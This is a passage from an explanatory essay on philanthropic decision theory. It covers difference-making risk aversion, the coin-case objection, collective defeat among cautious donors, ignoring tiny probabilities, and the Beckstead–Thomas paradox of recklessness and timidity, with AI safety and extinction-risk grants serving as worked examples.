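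The models also leave out diminishing returns and compare causes one at a time. A donor deciding how to divide a budget, or what to fund over many years, might reach different conclusions. Duffy describes many of her inputs as guesses or matters of judgement, and says the study cannot settle how cost-effective each cause is.

### Later tools

Rethink Priorities' leaders decided to apply Buchak's rule and weighted linear utility to their own choices, alongside expected value. They hoped to find options that look good under several rules, and gave cage-free campaigns as an example.

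The organisation also released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, an online calculator in which donors can enter their own assumptions. One existential risk project in the calculator has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk of extinction and a 30% chance that it raises the risk, by 30% as much as it would have lowered it. The overall chance of raising the risk is therefore 0.8%. The project does good on average, but nearly all of the calculator's risk-averse scores for it are negative.

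In 2024 Rethink Priorities added a Portfolio Builder Tool, whose decision rules include aversion to risk in the difference a donor makes. Duffy had listed comparing whole portfolios as a task for later research. Spreading money across projects can reduce the chance of achieving nothing, as it did for Mustafa. But it helps less with backfires, because a donor who funds ten AI projects, each of which might speed up dangerous development, has ten chances to do harm.

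## Whether caring about one's own difference is compatible with benevolence

In Rethink Priorities' models, a donor who is moderately averse to risk in the difference she makes turns down every existential risk project. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this is a responsible way to help other people, though the donor may well see it as one. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better, and they argue that this kind of risk aversion can lead a donor to choose an option plainly worse for the world.

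### Hoping for a worse disaster

A mild version of the problem arises without any uncertainty. Jon is about to join a rescue effort after a landslide in a nearby town. If the disaster is severe, his help will save six more people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two more people and one will still die. If Jon always prefers to make a bigger difference, he will hope that the disaster is severe.

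The same wish would look absurd if Jon were the one in danger. Suppose a severe disease would take 20 years off his life and therapy could restore six of them, while a mild disease would take three years and therapy could restore two. He would be crazy to hope for the severe disease so that he could win back more years, because even with therapy he would die 13 years sooner than with the mild one. Greaves and colleagues quote the economist Brian Duncan, who made a similar point about donors in 2004: "an impact philanthropist cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves."

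This example is weak evidence against Jon's attitude, because he will join the rescue either way and has no control over the landslide. If he could make the disaster milder, he would want to, because the lives saved would count towards the difference he made. A stronger objection needs a case in which the desire to make a difference leads someone to act worse.

### The coin case

Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and a donor can do nothing or choose one of two options. The table shows how good the world will be in each case, where x is a small positive number.

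| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Heads could mean that the rains come, and tails that they fail. Option A would then be a clinic that does the same amount of good either way, and option B would be a food reserve that is useful only if the rains fail.

One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one state that could occur. Neither A nor B statewise dominates the other, since A is better if the coin lands heads and B is better if it lands tails. Stochastic dominance, introduced earlier, ignores which state leads to which outcome. Both options are certain to reach at least 10 and have a 50% chance of reaching at least 20. Only B has any chance of reaching 20 + x, so B stochastically dominates A.

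Greaves and colleagues support this comparison with a third option, C, which leads to 10 on heads and 20 on tails. C is A with the two sides of the coin swapped. A benevolent donor has no reason to care which side goes with which outcome, so she should be indifferent between A and C. B is as good as C on heads and better on tails, so she should prefer B to C, and therefore B to A.

A donor who is averse to risk in her own impact may choose A instead. She subtracts what would have happened anyway, so A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds either nothing or 20 + x. If x were zero, both options would add 10 on average, and she would prefer A because it is certain. She will still prefer A when x is slightly above zero, unless her preferences change abruptly as x increases. This holds whatever formula she uses to account for risk.

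With the square-root utility function from earlier sections, A has a utility of √10, or about 3.16, and B has an expected utility of ½√(20 + x). She prefers A as long as x is below 20. If x is 19, for example, A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, B gives it an even chance of 10 or 39, and she still chooses A. (The 2022 working paper gives the limit as 2.5. That figure fits a slightly different case in a talk on the work of Greaves and colleagues, in which B adds x on heads and 20 + x on tails.)

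The problem remains with milder risk aversion. A donor with a weighting function of q^1.27 would be almost indifferent between the extinction grant and the 200 lives, but would still choose A whenever x was below about 4.

Her mistake is to treat doing nothing as equally good in both states. B does all its good in the state where the world would otherwise be at zero, which makes it a kind of insurance, but she sees only that it might achieve nothing. A donor averse to risk in how the world turns out would choose B for any positive x.

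### What follows from the objection

Greaves and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in *Philosophical Studies* in June 2024. They conclude that preferences that can favour a stochastically dominated option do not track what is better for the world, and so cannot be purely benevolent. They leave open whether such preferences are morally wrong, since other things may matter besides benevolence. But they say that benevolence is often the most important consideration, and that many people with these preferences believe they are acting out of benevolence.

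This objection to risk aversion has no direct counterpart for ambiguity aversion. Suppose a donor considers several sets of probabilities possible, and B dominates A under all of them. B then makes a bigger expected difference under every set, so both its lowest and its highest expected differences are bigger than A's. A risk-neutral donor who uses the alpha-maxmin rule will therefore choose B. She still faces a separate objection about what happens when several donors act on such preferences, which the next section covers.

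The objection also does not count directly against a donor who saves the 200 lives, because neither grant in the running example dominates the other if everything else about the world is certain. A purely benevolent donor could choose the programme, but she would need an unusual attitude to risk. Even a risk-seeking donor who applied r(q) = √q to the value of the world would count the extinction grant as worth about 4,200 lives. The usual reason for choosing the programme is that the extinction grant will almost certainly achieve nothing, and the coin case shows that this reason can lead a donor to do less good.

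*Better difference-making views* raises the possibility that a donor could reply that only statewise dominance matters, since a stochastically dominated choice can still leave the world better off in some states. If the coin lands heads, A is 10 units better than B, but if it lands tails, which is just as likely, A is more than 10 units worse. To prefer A, the donor has to give extra weight to what happens on heads, and the only thing that distinguishes heads is that the world was going to be better off anyway. Most people who care about others would be inclined to give the extra weight to tails.

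### Acting on what a donor can know

Hayley Clatterbuck, who helped devise Rethink Priorities' difference-making rule, accepts that such rules can recommend dominated options. She suggests that a donor might still use one as a practical way of doing the most good, because a donor to a malaria charity can estimate what her gift will add but has no idea how much value the world will contain. Clatterbuck compares this with caring for family. People know their relatives' needs best, so everyone may be better off if each person looks after their own family.

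The strategy works only in some circumstances, just as caring for one's own family does less good when the family is already comfortable and strangers are cheaper to help. The argument also has a gap. Ignorance of the world's total value is a good reason to think about differences, but it gives a donor no reason to be risk-averse about them. A risk-neutral donor doesn't need to know the total either, since ranking her options by expected difference gives the same order as ranking them by expected total value.

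If a donor is risk-averse, what would happen without her matters a great deal. Clatterbuck imagines someone who must pay a bookmaker $1,000 by tomorrow to avoid a beating. If he has $950, he should look for a safe way to make $50, but if he has only $100, he should probably try a long shot. Someone who looked only at possible winnings would treat the two situations alike.

Clatterbuck also points out that the coin case depends on a link between the state of the world and the success of the grant. We can remove the link by letting a second coin decide whether B works. B's four equally likely results are then 0, 10, 20 + x and 30 + x. A guarantees at least 10, so B no longer dominates it. More generally, B will not dominate A if a grant's success is independent of everything else, the worst that A can add is better than the worst that B can add, and there is some limit to how bad the rest of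 the world could be.

Without such a limit, even independence may not be enough, because background uncertainty may make the option with the higher expected value dominant, by a result in Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). A grant to prevent extinction isn't independent anyway, since it succeeds only in futures where humanity would otherwise have been lost. The defence therefore doesn't apply to the donor most likely to appeal to it.

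Another safeguard would be to discard every dominated option first and apply the difference-making rule to the rest. To do this, she would need to know how good the world might be without her, which she was supposed to be able to ignore under this strategy. A tiny change in an option could also reverse her preferences. With r(q) = q², she values A's certain 10 units at 10 and option C's even chance of 0 or 20 at only 5. But if A were 0.01 units worse in both states, C would dominate it, and she would have to discard A even though she had valued it twice as highly as C.

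*Better difference-making views* considers another practical defence. People who judge acts only by their consequences may undervalue cooperation and following social norms, and the essay mentions a recent large financial fraud as an example of where this can lead. Caution about doing harm might therefore improve their results even by their own standards. The essay doesn't find this a convincing reason to think the attitude is morally correct, and suggests there may be better ways to prevent such harm. For instance, a rule against fraud would not discourage anyone from funding AI safety research.

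### Repairing the rule

The essay also proposes changes to the rule itself. The previous section on difference-making discussed some of them as ways to avoid favouring inaction or existing plans. The changes give mixed results in the coin case. The table uses r(q) = q², except for the S-shaped function, which uses square roots.

| Version of the rule | Choice in the coin case, if x = 1 | Choice in the running example |
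|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing as the baseline | A | Health programme |
| S-shaped utility function | A | Health programme |
| Outcomes sorted before subtracting | B | Health programme |
| Each option as the baseline in turn | B | Extinction grant |
| Worst available outcome as the baseline | B | Extinction grant |

The S-shaped function doesn't help here because it only changes how a donor treats losses. Neither A nor B makes the world worse than doing nothing would, so she gets the same answer as before.

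A more effective response is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before subtracting those of doing nothing. Doing nothing leads to 0 and 10, option A to 10 and 20, and option B to 10 and 20 + x. A therefore adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and 10 + x. B is now better for any positive x, and sorting will always favour a dominant option. Sorting leaves the running example unchanged, so a donor can meet the objection and still save the 200 lives.

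In exchange, she gives up much of what made the view appealing. She is no longer measuring the difference she would actually make, since B never adds 10 in any real state; it adds either nothing or 20 + x. Her choice can also depend on creatures that neither grant affects. Suppose she is uncertain about the welfare of distant wild animals, by the equivalent of many trillions of lives. Sorting would then spread the extinction grant's benefit across almost every possible level of the world's value, so the grant would look much like a certain gain of 8,000 lives, and she would choose it over the health programme. The essay considers leaving unaffected creatures out of the sorting, but the rule could then recommend dominated options again.

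Using each option as the baseline in turn goes too far, because it can cancel the effect of risk aversion entirely. In the coin case with x = 1, switching from A to B either loses 10 or gains 11, which is worth −4.75. Switching from B to A either gains 10 or loses 11, which is worth −5.75, so B comes out ahead by 1. In the running example, the switch to the extinction grant was worth about −200 and the switch back about −15,800. The extinction grant comes out ahead by 15,600, which is twice the gap in expected lives between the two grants (8,000 − 200 = 7,800). With r(q) = q², the difference between the two switches is always twice the gap in expected value, so the donor ranks every grant as a risk-neutral donor would.

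Other risk-averse functions don't cancel out so neatly, but with them the ranking of two grants can change when a third becomes available. The ranking may also depend on how the donor counts her options. For example, if she could press a button with either hand, it isn't clear whether she has one option or two, even though it doesn't matter which hand she uses. According to the essay, some oddities of this kind are acceptable if there is a good explanation for them, but by its own account it explains only a few.

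She also chooses B if she measures from the worst available outcome. But that baseline has the same value in every state, so she is then averse to risk in how good the world is. In the running example, that aversion makes the extinction grant worth 72 times as much as the health programme. She answers the objection by adopting the attitude that Greaves and colleagues already recommend to risk-averse donors.

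### Whether things getting better has its own value

Clatterbuck also suggests that making a difference might be valuable in itself. If so, a donor could reasonably want to secure some of that value rather than gamble with it. One of her arguments compares two people whose lives contain the same total happiness. Tim starts out depressed and lonely, but his life steadily improves. Jim starts out happy, then loses his friends and ends up miserable. Many people think Tim has the better life, which suggests that improvement matters as well as the total. If the same is true of the world, a risk-averse donor has a reason to prefer grants that are likely to make things better.

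But Tim's life improves over time, which is different from being better than it would have been without the donor. A grant that prevents extinction may make an immense difference, yet leave the world no better than it was the year before. If improvement over time does make an outcome better, it should already count towards how good that outcome is. We could revise the numbers in the coin case accordingly, and a benevolent donor should still avoid an option that is dominated on the revised numbers.

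### Being the one who did it

Many people think it matters morally whether a person actually caused a good or bad result. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck, Clatterbuck describes two drunk drivers, Sam and Pam, who are equally likely to kill someone. Sam gets home safely, but a child runs in front of Pam's car and she cannot swerve in time. People judge Pam more harshly, although Sam would have done the same in her place. Similarly, a donor whose project succeeds may deserve more credit than one whose equally promising project fails. Donors would then have a reason to be careful that their own grants work.

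This is a better account of how people judge one another afterwards than of how they should choose. Before setting out, Sam and Pam had the same reason not to drive, which was the danger to other people. Similarly, we admire successful donors more, but that doesn't mean a donor should fund whatever is most likely to win her admiration.

William MacAskill, one of Greaves's co-authors, illustrates this problem with a rescue. A paramedic is about to save someone's life when a passer-by pushes her aside to do it himself, less competently. If being the cause of a good result is always valuable, the passer-by has some reason to do this, even though it puts the patient in more danger. Clatterbuck concedes that this objection is very difficult for the view and considers two amendments.

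Perhaps it matters only that someone makes a difference, no matter who. Then the passer-by has no reason to interfere, but the donor also has no special reason to care about her own record. Or perhaps people get credit only if they make the good result more likely. The passer-by makes it less likely, so he gets none. (If he only had to avoid making it less likely, he would still have a reason to push aside an equally skilled paramedic.) But if credit depends on improving the patient's chances, being the cause has little value apart from improving the outcome, and a donor who is risk-averse about her improvements faces the coin case again.

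### Wanting one's life to have meaning

Greaves and colleagues suggest that people may keep these preferences, despite the arguments against them, because they want their own lives to be meaningful and mistake this for wanting the world to be better. A person who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation and saves hundreds of children has done something significant with her life. If she spends the same money on preventing extinction, her sacrifice will almost certainly achieve nothing.

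They doubt that the desire can justify the preferences for most donors. Someone who hopes to find meaning by being benevolent has little reason to seek it by acting less benevolently. They compare her with Jim, a traveller in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, to show what a real moral conflict looks like. Jim can save 19 captives only by shooting a twentieth himself. Many people think he has a strong moral reason to refuse, even though shooting would do more good. The donor has no comparable reason, because she chose her cautious grants as a way of being benevolent.

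Clatterbuck replies that the attitude isn't always about one's own life. Suppose a major philanthropist moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to helping farmed insects. She thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects are sentient, but there are so many of them that she expects to do more good. An onlooker whose own life is no less meaningful as a result might still protest that she has almost certainly wasted the money. Clatterbuck thinks meaning is a more convincing reason when it belongs to humanity or to a moral community. If humanity spent everything it had on preventing an AI disaster that was never going to happen, that would be a tragic waste.

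The example shows that people can dislike futile giving without being self-centred, but the onlooker could still recommend option A to Jane, so the coin case counts against this version too. People also don't usually think a town wasted its money on a fire brigade in a year without fires. Their discomfort with Jane may come from doubts about her 1% estimate, or from concern for the children who lose their help. Part of humanity's tragedy would be that it spent everything it had, which a risk-neutral planner would also avoid once further spending did less good.

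A donor can want meaning for her own sake without being confused, and nobody has to devote every dollar to benevolence. But by choosing the health programme over the extinction grant, she gives up 7,800 lives in expectation. If she mainly wants to know that she has helped somebody, she could spend $25,000 of her $1 million on the programme, which would save five people, and put the rest towards reducing the risk of extinction. Assuming both grants can be divided this way, she would give up only 195 expected lives. The formulas for difference-making risk aversion, however, imply that she should keep funding the programme after the first five lives. With r(q) = q², the two-hundredth certain life counts as much as the first. With square-root utility it counts for much less, but still for about 80 times as much as the chance of preventing extinction that the same $5,000 would buy. Few people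 would need to save 200 lives to feel that their own lives had meaning.

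## What happens when many donors all play safe

A donor who plays safe gives up some expected good for better odds of having helped. When several donors do this at once, the combined result can be certain to be worse than another they could have achieved together. Greaves and colleagues treat this as a second reason, alongside the coin case, to doubt that risk aversion about one's own impact is benevolent.

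### Rio and Renzo

In their example, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives for certain but also does a small harm, as bad as losing x lives. Each risky project has an equal chance of saving four people or nobody. The risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so if both donors choose them, one saves four people and the other nobody. For instance, Rio might fund flood defences and Renzo drought-resistant seed, in a region that will have either a very wet year or a very dry one.

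The table shows the total number of lives saved, after subtracting the harm.

| | Rio plays safe | Rio takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo plays safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Renzo takes the risk | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

Rio and Renzo save four people whatever the weather if both take the risk, but achieve the equivalent of only 4 − 2x lives if both play safe. But Rio looks at his own contribution, which is either 2 − x for certain or an even chance of zero or four. With r(q) = q², he values the risky project at 0.25 × 4, or one life, so he plays safe as long as x is below 1. Renzo reasons the same way. If x is 0.9, together they achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives when they could have saved four for certain. With the much milder function q^1.27, they still play safe until x reaches about 0.34.

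Talking to each other would not help Rio and Renzo, because the number of lives Rio adds doesn't depend on what Renzo does, and so Rio prefers the safe project either way. A binding agreement would help. Suppose Renzo will play safe unless Rio signs a contract committing them both to the risky projects. If Rio does nothing, the total is 2 − x lives, and if he signs, it is 4. Signing is therefore certain to add 2 + x lives, which is more than the 2 − x he would add by playing safe alone, so Rio would sign even if he were extremely risk-averse.

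Without such a contract, neither donor can change both choices. In a talk on the work, Greaves mentions this as a reason someone might not be troubled by the example.

### Strong collective defeat

Benevolent people can also end up with a worse result than they could have had. Greaves and colleagues give several examples about lunch. Douglas and Gustav fail to meet because each is wrong about which restaurant the other will choose. Malin and Jill both prefer curry, but each expects the other to go for pizza, so they meet for pizza. Thomas and Lél disagree about what would happen if one of them went for pizza alone, so both choose pizza, though they would rather have had curry together. These results come from mistaken beliefs, unlucky expectations or a disagreement about the facts.

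To exclude such cases, the authors use the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would rather switch, given what everyone else is doing. A group's preferences exhibit strong collective defeat if, in some situation where the members agree on the probabilities, every Nash equilibrium is statewise dominated by another combination of choices open to them. Rio and Renzo's preferences fit this definition when x is small, because their only equilibrium is for both to play safe, and taking both risks is better in every state.

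Two donors who are averse to risk in how the world turns out would be in a better position. If Renzo takes the risk, Rio wants to take it too, because that makes the total certain. If Renzo plays safe, Rio may prefer to play safe as well. They could get stuck in this worse equilibrium, but a phone call would be enough for them to agree to both take the risk.

Risk-neutral donors who agree about what is good and how likely it is can never suffer strong collective defeat. The proof is short:

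1. These donors assign the same expected utility to every combination of choices.
2. Take a combination with the highest expected utility. If everyone else plays their part in it, no donor can do better by switching, because every alternative has an expected utility that is no higher. The combination is therefore a Nash equilibrium.
3. No other combination dominates it. A dominating combination would be at least as good in every state and better in some possible state, so it would have a higher expected utility.

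The proof requires only that donors share a utility function, so it also covers donors who are equally risk-averse about the world, but not those who are risk-averse to different degrees. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Hong dislikes risk in the total number of lives saved, and Liu is risk-neutral. The table adds simple figures to their example. Where it gives two numbers, the first is the lives saved if a coin lands heads and the second is the lives saved if it lands tails.

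| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| Hong chooses B | 98 | 49 or 149 |

Neither Hong nor Liu cares who does the saving. Both prefer B whatever the other does, Hong because it narrows the spread of outcomes and Liu because it saves one more person on average. They therefore both choose B and save either 49 or 149 people, depending on the coin. If both had chosen A, they would have saved one more person whichever way the coin landed.

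The authors suggest two ways to deal with this case. Perhaps benevolence requires one particular attitude to risk, so Hong or Liu is not fully benevolent. Or perhaps the definition should exclude differences in risk aversion, as it already excludes differences in belief. The second option seems more natural, but it adds to the authors' own worry that the definition may look designed to count against only the preferences they want to criticise.

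They reply that each exclusion removes a cause of failure other than the preferences in question. They also argue that benevolence counts as a virtue because benevolent people tend to make things go better, and that this should hold for groups as well as individuals. They don't claim the argument is conclusive. The coin case is the stronger objection, because it involves one donor who could have chosen the better option alone.

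### Two donors and an unfamiliar urn

Donors who are averse to ambiguity in their own impact avoid the objection from the coin case, but they can still suffer collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues show this with Ellsberg's two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and red balls, and the other holds an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball from each urn, and Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more, say 10.5.

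If both bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they save 10.5 lives for certain with the unknown urn, or 10 with the known one. But suppose each thinks her chance with the unknown urn is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and puts a weight of 0.75 on the lowest expected value and 0.25 on the highest. She values that bet at 0.75 × 4.2 + 0.25 × 6.3, or about 4.7 lives, and a bet on the known urn at 5. Both therefore choose the known urn, and would switch only if a win on the unknown one saved more than about 11.1 lives.

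If they disliked ambiguity in the total instead, this would not be their only stable choice. If one of them bet on the unknown urn, the other would have a reason to bet on it too, because their bets together would remove all the uncertainty.

Donors to AI safety could face a similar choice. Suppose a dangerous system is coming and exactly one of two research approaches would make it safe, but nobody knows how likely each is to be the right one. If two donors each fund a different approach, the right one is sure to get some money. But if each donor declines to fund either because the chance of making a difference is unclear, both approaches may go unfunded.

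### Ten thousand independent donors

Perfect anticorrelation is rare, but many independent gambles can have nearly the same effect. Rethink Priorities describes a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. With r(q) = q², a donor who cares about her own impact values the long shot at only 0.12 lives and the safer option at about 9.8.

Now suppose many donors face this choice, and the success of each project is independent of the others. If n donors take the long shot, the chance that exactly k of them succeed follows the binomial formula:

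P(k) = [n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The safer projects follow the same formula with the two probabilities swapped. Comparing the two totals gives these results:

| Donors | Average lives saved if all play safe | Average lives saved if all take long shots | Successes the long shots typically need | Chance that the long shots save more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 12 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 990 | 1,200 | 1 | 63% |
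| 1,000 | 9,900 | 12,000 | 9 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 99,000 | 120,000 | 83 | 96% |

With 100 donors, one success is enough, because it saves 1,200 people and the safer projects can save at most 1,000. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 donors, the long shots need nine successes and average ten, so the chance of getting enough is only slightly higher. With 10,000 donors, they need 83 and average 100, which is a much wider margin.

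The chance doesn't rise steadily with the number of donors. It is about 70% with 119 donors but only about 37% with 130, because the group then needs two successes instead of one to beat the safer projects. A small group could therefore be more likely than not to do worse by taking long shots, even though every long shot is better on average.

If 10,000 donors all played safe, they would save about 21,000 fewer lives on average than if they all took long shots, but each would have a 99% chance of personally saving someone, compared with 1% with a long shot. The long shots would together do worse about 4% of the time, so this is not collective defeat in the strict sense. Still, someone who cared about the people in danger, and knew that 10,000 donors faced this choice, would want them to take the long shots.

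Giving through a large fund doesn't necessarily make the choice easier for a donor who is risk-averse about her own impact. The fund's results may be predictable, but if her money pays for one extra long shot, there is still a 99% chance that it achieves nothing. She would feel more secure only if the fund could spread her money across many projects, each of which would do a little more good with a little more money.

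### Why extinction grants don't average out

The same reasoning is much less helpful to donors trying to prevent extinction. If 1,000 donors each make the extinction grant and the effects add up, they lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They therefore have only a 0.1% chance of saving more lives than they would through the health programme, compared with 67% for 1,000 donors taking the independent long shots. Even 10,000 donors making the extinction grant would have only a 1% chance.

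Part of the reason is that one in a million is such a small chance. If the donors lived on different planets, each with 8 billion people and its own risk of extinction, it would take millions of donors to make saving even one planet likely. Ten million donors would save ten planets on average and almost certainly save at least one.

On a single planet, even ten million donors could not achieve this. If the starting risk of extinction is 10%, then 100,000 grants would remove all of it, and further grants would have no effect. Even then, there would be a 90% chance that humanity would have survived without any of the grants. The chance that donors change whether humanity survives cannot exceed the starting risk, however many of them give.

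Funding many projects can still reduce some of the uncertainty about what an AI safety programme will achieve. If 100 research projects each have an independent one-in-ten chance of producing something useful, at least one almost certainly will. But their chances of being needed are not independent, because they all depend on whether the same catastrophe would otherwise happen. A funder can therefore be confident that a large portfolio will produce useful research, while believing that it will probably not prevent a catastrophe.

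For this reason, donors who all choose the health programme over the extinction grants do not suffer collective defeat. In most states of the world, they save many more lives than they would have by making the grants. The case for the extinction grants has to rest on the enormous value of success, not on a large group being likely to do better by making them.

This also limits a common argument for maximising expected value, that it is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy in the long run. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the argument works only for some kinds of gamble. If even a long series of bets will almost certainly contain no win, refusing them is the policy most likely to turn out best. Someone who accepts the principle behind the argument would then have to reject expected value. Donors on one planet choosing between the extinction grants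 and the health programme are in this position.

### Whose difference should count

A donor could respond to Rio and Renzo's problem by caring about the difference her group makes instead of her own. Greaves and colleagues note that strong collective defeat cannot then occur within the group, since everyone in it has the same utility function and the earlier proof applies. If Rio and Renzo are averse to risk in the number of lives they save together, they both prefer the option that saves four for certain.

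In the running example, the donor's choice then depends on the size of the group. With r(q) = q² and constant returns, a single donor who judged all her grants together preferred the extinction grants only if they lowered extinction risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. The same threshold applies to a group. Reaching it would cost over $25 billion, about six times what Tuna and Moskovitz had given by late 2025.

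Milder risk aversion changes this figure dramatically:

| Weighting function | Donors needed, at $1 million each |
|---|---|
| q^1.31 | 7 |
| q^1.5 | More than 625 |
| q² | More than 25,000 |

The mildly cautious donor in Duffy's models, described by the function q^1.31, funded none of the existential risk projects. In the running example, which leaves out any danger of making things worse, she would refuse a single extinction grant but support it as part of a group of seven. For donors like her, whether to count their own difference or the group's matters as much as how cautious to be.

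If donors care about the difference the group makes, each donor's choice also depends on what the others do. With r(q) = q², the first extinction grant adds 0.008 weighted lives to the group's total, and each further grant adds more than the last. A donor should make the grant only if at least 12,500 others are already doing so, because otherwise it would add less than the 200 lives she could save through the health programme. Suppose there are 50,000 donors. By their shared standard, they would do twice as well if they all made extinction grants as they would if they all funded health programmes. But if they all start by funding health programmes, none of them has a reason to switch alone, so they would have to coordinate, like Malin and Jill.

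It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Greaves and colleagues ask why Rio and Renzo should count only each other, rather than everyone. If two foundations each care about their own joint results, they can face the same problem as two individuals. Widening the group avoids this, but the authors suspect that it shifts the aim from making a difference back towards ordinary benevolence. If the group includes everybody, the difference it makes includes most of what happens in the world. Being averse to risk in that difference is then close to being averse to risk in how the world turns out.

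The same question applies to Clatterbuck's appeal to the meaning of a moral community's efforts. A large community has more room for long shots, because its gambles can balance one another. But if the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, even a community that eliminated it would have a 90% chance of changing nothing. Wanting the community's efforts to matter could therefore still lead people to spend less on AI safety.

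A larger group doesn't solve the problem in the coin case either. A group that is averse to risk in its joint impact would still choose option A, which adds 10 units for certain, over the better option B.

A donor who judges her gifts by their results may also see no reason to consider the group. If 999 other people will fund health programmes whatever she does, the good they could do by all switching doesn't affect what her own $1 million will achieve. The group's prospects matter when her choice affects other people's, as Rio's signature did, or when the value of her grant depends on their grants.

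### Donors who ignore tiny probabilities

Collective problems also arise when donors treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen examines the No Difference Argument, which holds that our chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe occurs is so small that we should ignore it. In her example, a donor called Shivani has $10,000, which Kosonen assumes could either save about two lives through the Against Malaria Foundation or lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion.

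Shivani compares the AI grant with doing nothing:

| | Catastrophe either way | The grant prevents it | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| AI safety grant | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If she ignores chances as small as one in 10 billion, she drops the middle column. The grant then looks no better than doing nothing, so she gives the money to the malaria charity. She still counts the 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, but ignores the chance that her own money would prevent it.

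Suppose ten million people like Shivani each have $10,000. If their effects add up, together they could remove the entire 0.1% risk. Kosonen suggests elsewhere in the thesis that one in 2,000 is probably too large a chance to ignore, so by that standard the group should take its one-in-a-thousand chance seriously, even though each member ignores her own part in it.

The problem is clearer when the danger is certain. Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), which the forum post *Summary* describes, gives an example in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. There are many possible defences, each with a small cost and a very low chance of working. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance. Launching them all would give humanity a better than 99.99% chance of survival. But if 10,000 people each control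 one defence and ignore chances that small, nobody launches anything.

Unlike Rio and Renzo, these people need not be risk-averse. They fail because a rule that treats each small chance as zero also treats the sum of those chances as zero. Kosonen calls such conflicts each-we dilemmas. She considers a remedy called collective difference-making, in which people look at the chance that the group makes a difference, and discusses reasons for and against it. One difficulty, which also arises for Rio and Renzo, is that someone has to decide who belongs to the group.

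The rule also treats large and small donors differently. By Kosonen's figures, $100 million spent on AI safety would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, if returns were constant. Suppose two foundations have $60 million each and ignore any chance below one in a million. Each would turn down AI safety work, but if they merged, they would have a reason to fund it with the same $120 million.

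## Expected value with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Donors who ignore very small probabilities usually want to avoid what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any certain good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Risk-neutral donors cannot avoid it. For any probability p above zero, they would choose a chance p of saving more than v/p lives over saving v lives for certain. For example, they would give up saving 200 lives for certain to take a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving slightly more than 200 trillion trillion.

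Ordinary risk aversion doesn't stop enormous stakes from outweighing tiny probabilities. A donor who applies the weighting function r(q) = q² to the lives she saves would still take the same chance once the prize reached about 2 × 10⁵⁰ lives.

The extinction grant is a much milder case. Someone could think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth more than 200 lives, and still deny that every smaller chance would be worth taking if it could save enough people. But it is hard to find a reasonable point at which to stop accepting smaller chances of saving more people.

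### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. This looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each new ticket gives ten times as many years as the last and is 0.1% less likely to work.

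| Trades accepted | Chance that the ticket works | Years of happy life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 693 | About 50% | 10⁶⁹³ |
| 13,809 | About one in a million | 10¹³·⁸⁰⁹ |
| 50,000 | Less than one in 10²¹ | 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ |

(The dots in the last two exponents separate thousands.) Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so a risk-neutral person accepts every trade. She ends up with a ticket that will almost certainly fail, and she dies that night.

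Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Some tiny chance of a big enough prize is better than any sure good.
- **Timidity.** In some cases, no finite increase in a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- **Non-transitivity.** One gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

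The proof generalises the devil's trades. If timidity is false, each gamble in the chain can be followed by a better one with a slightly lower probability of success. A finite number of these small reductions can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure thing at the start, so recklessness is true.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity and concentrate on the other two, both of which they find implausible.

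### What timidity and recklessness cost

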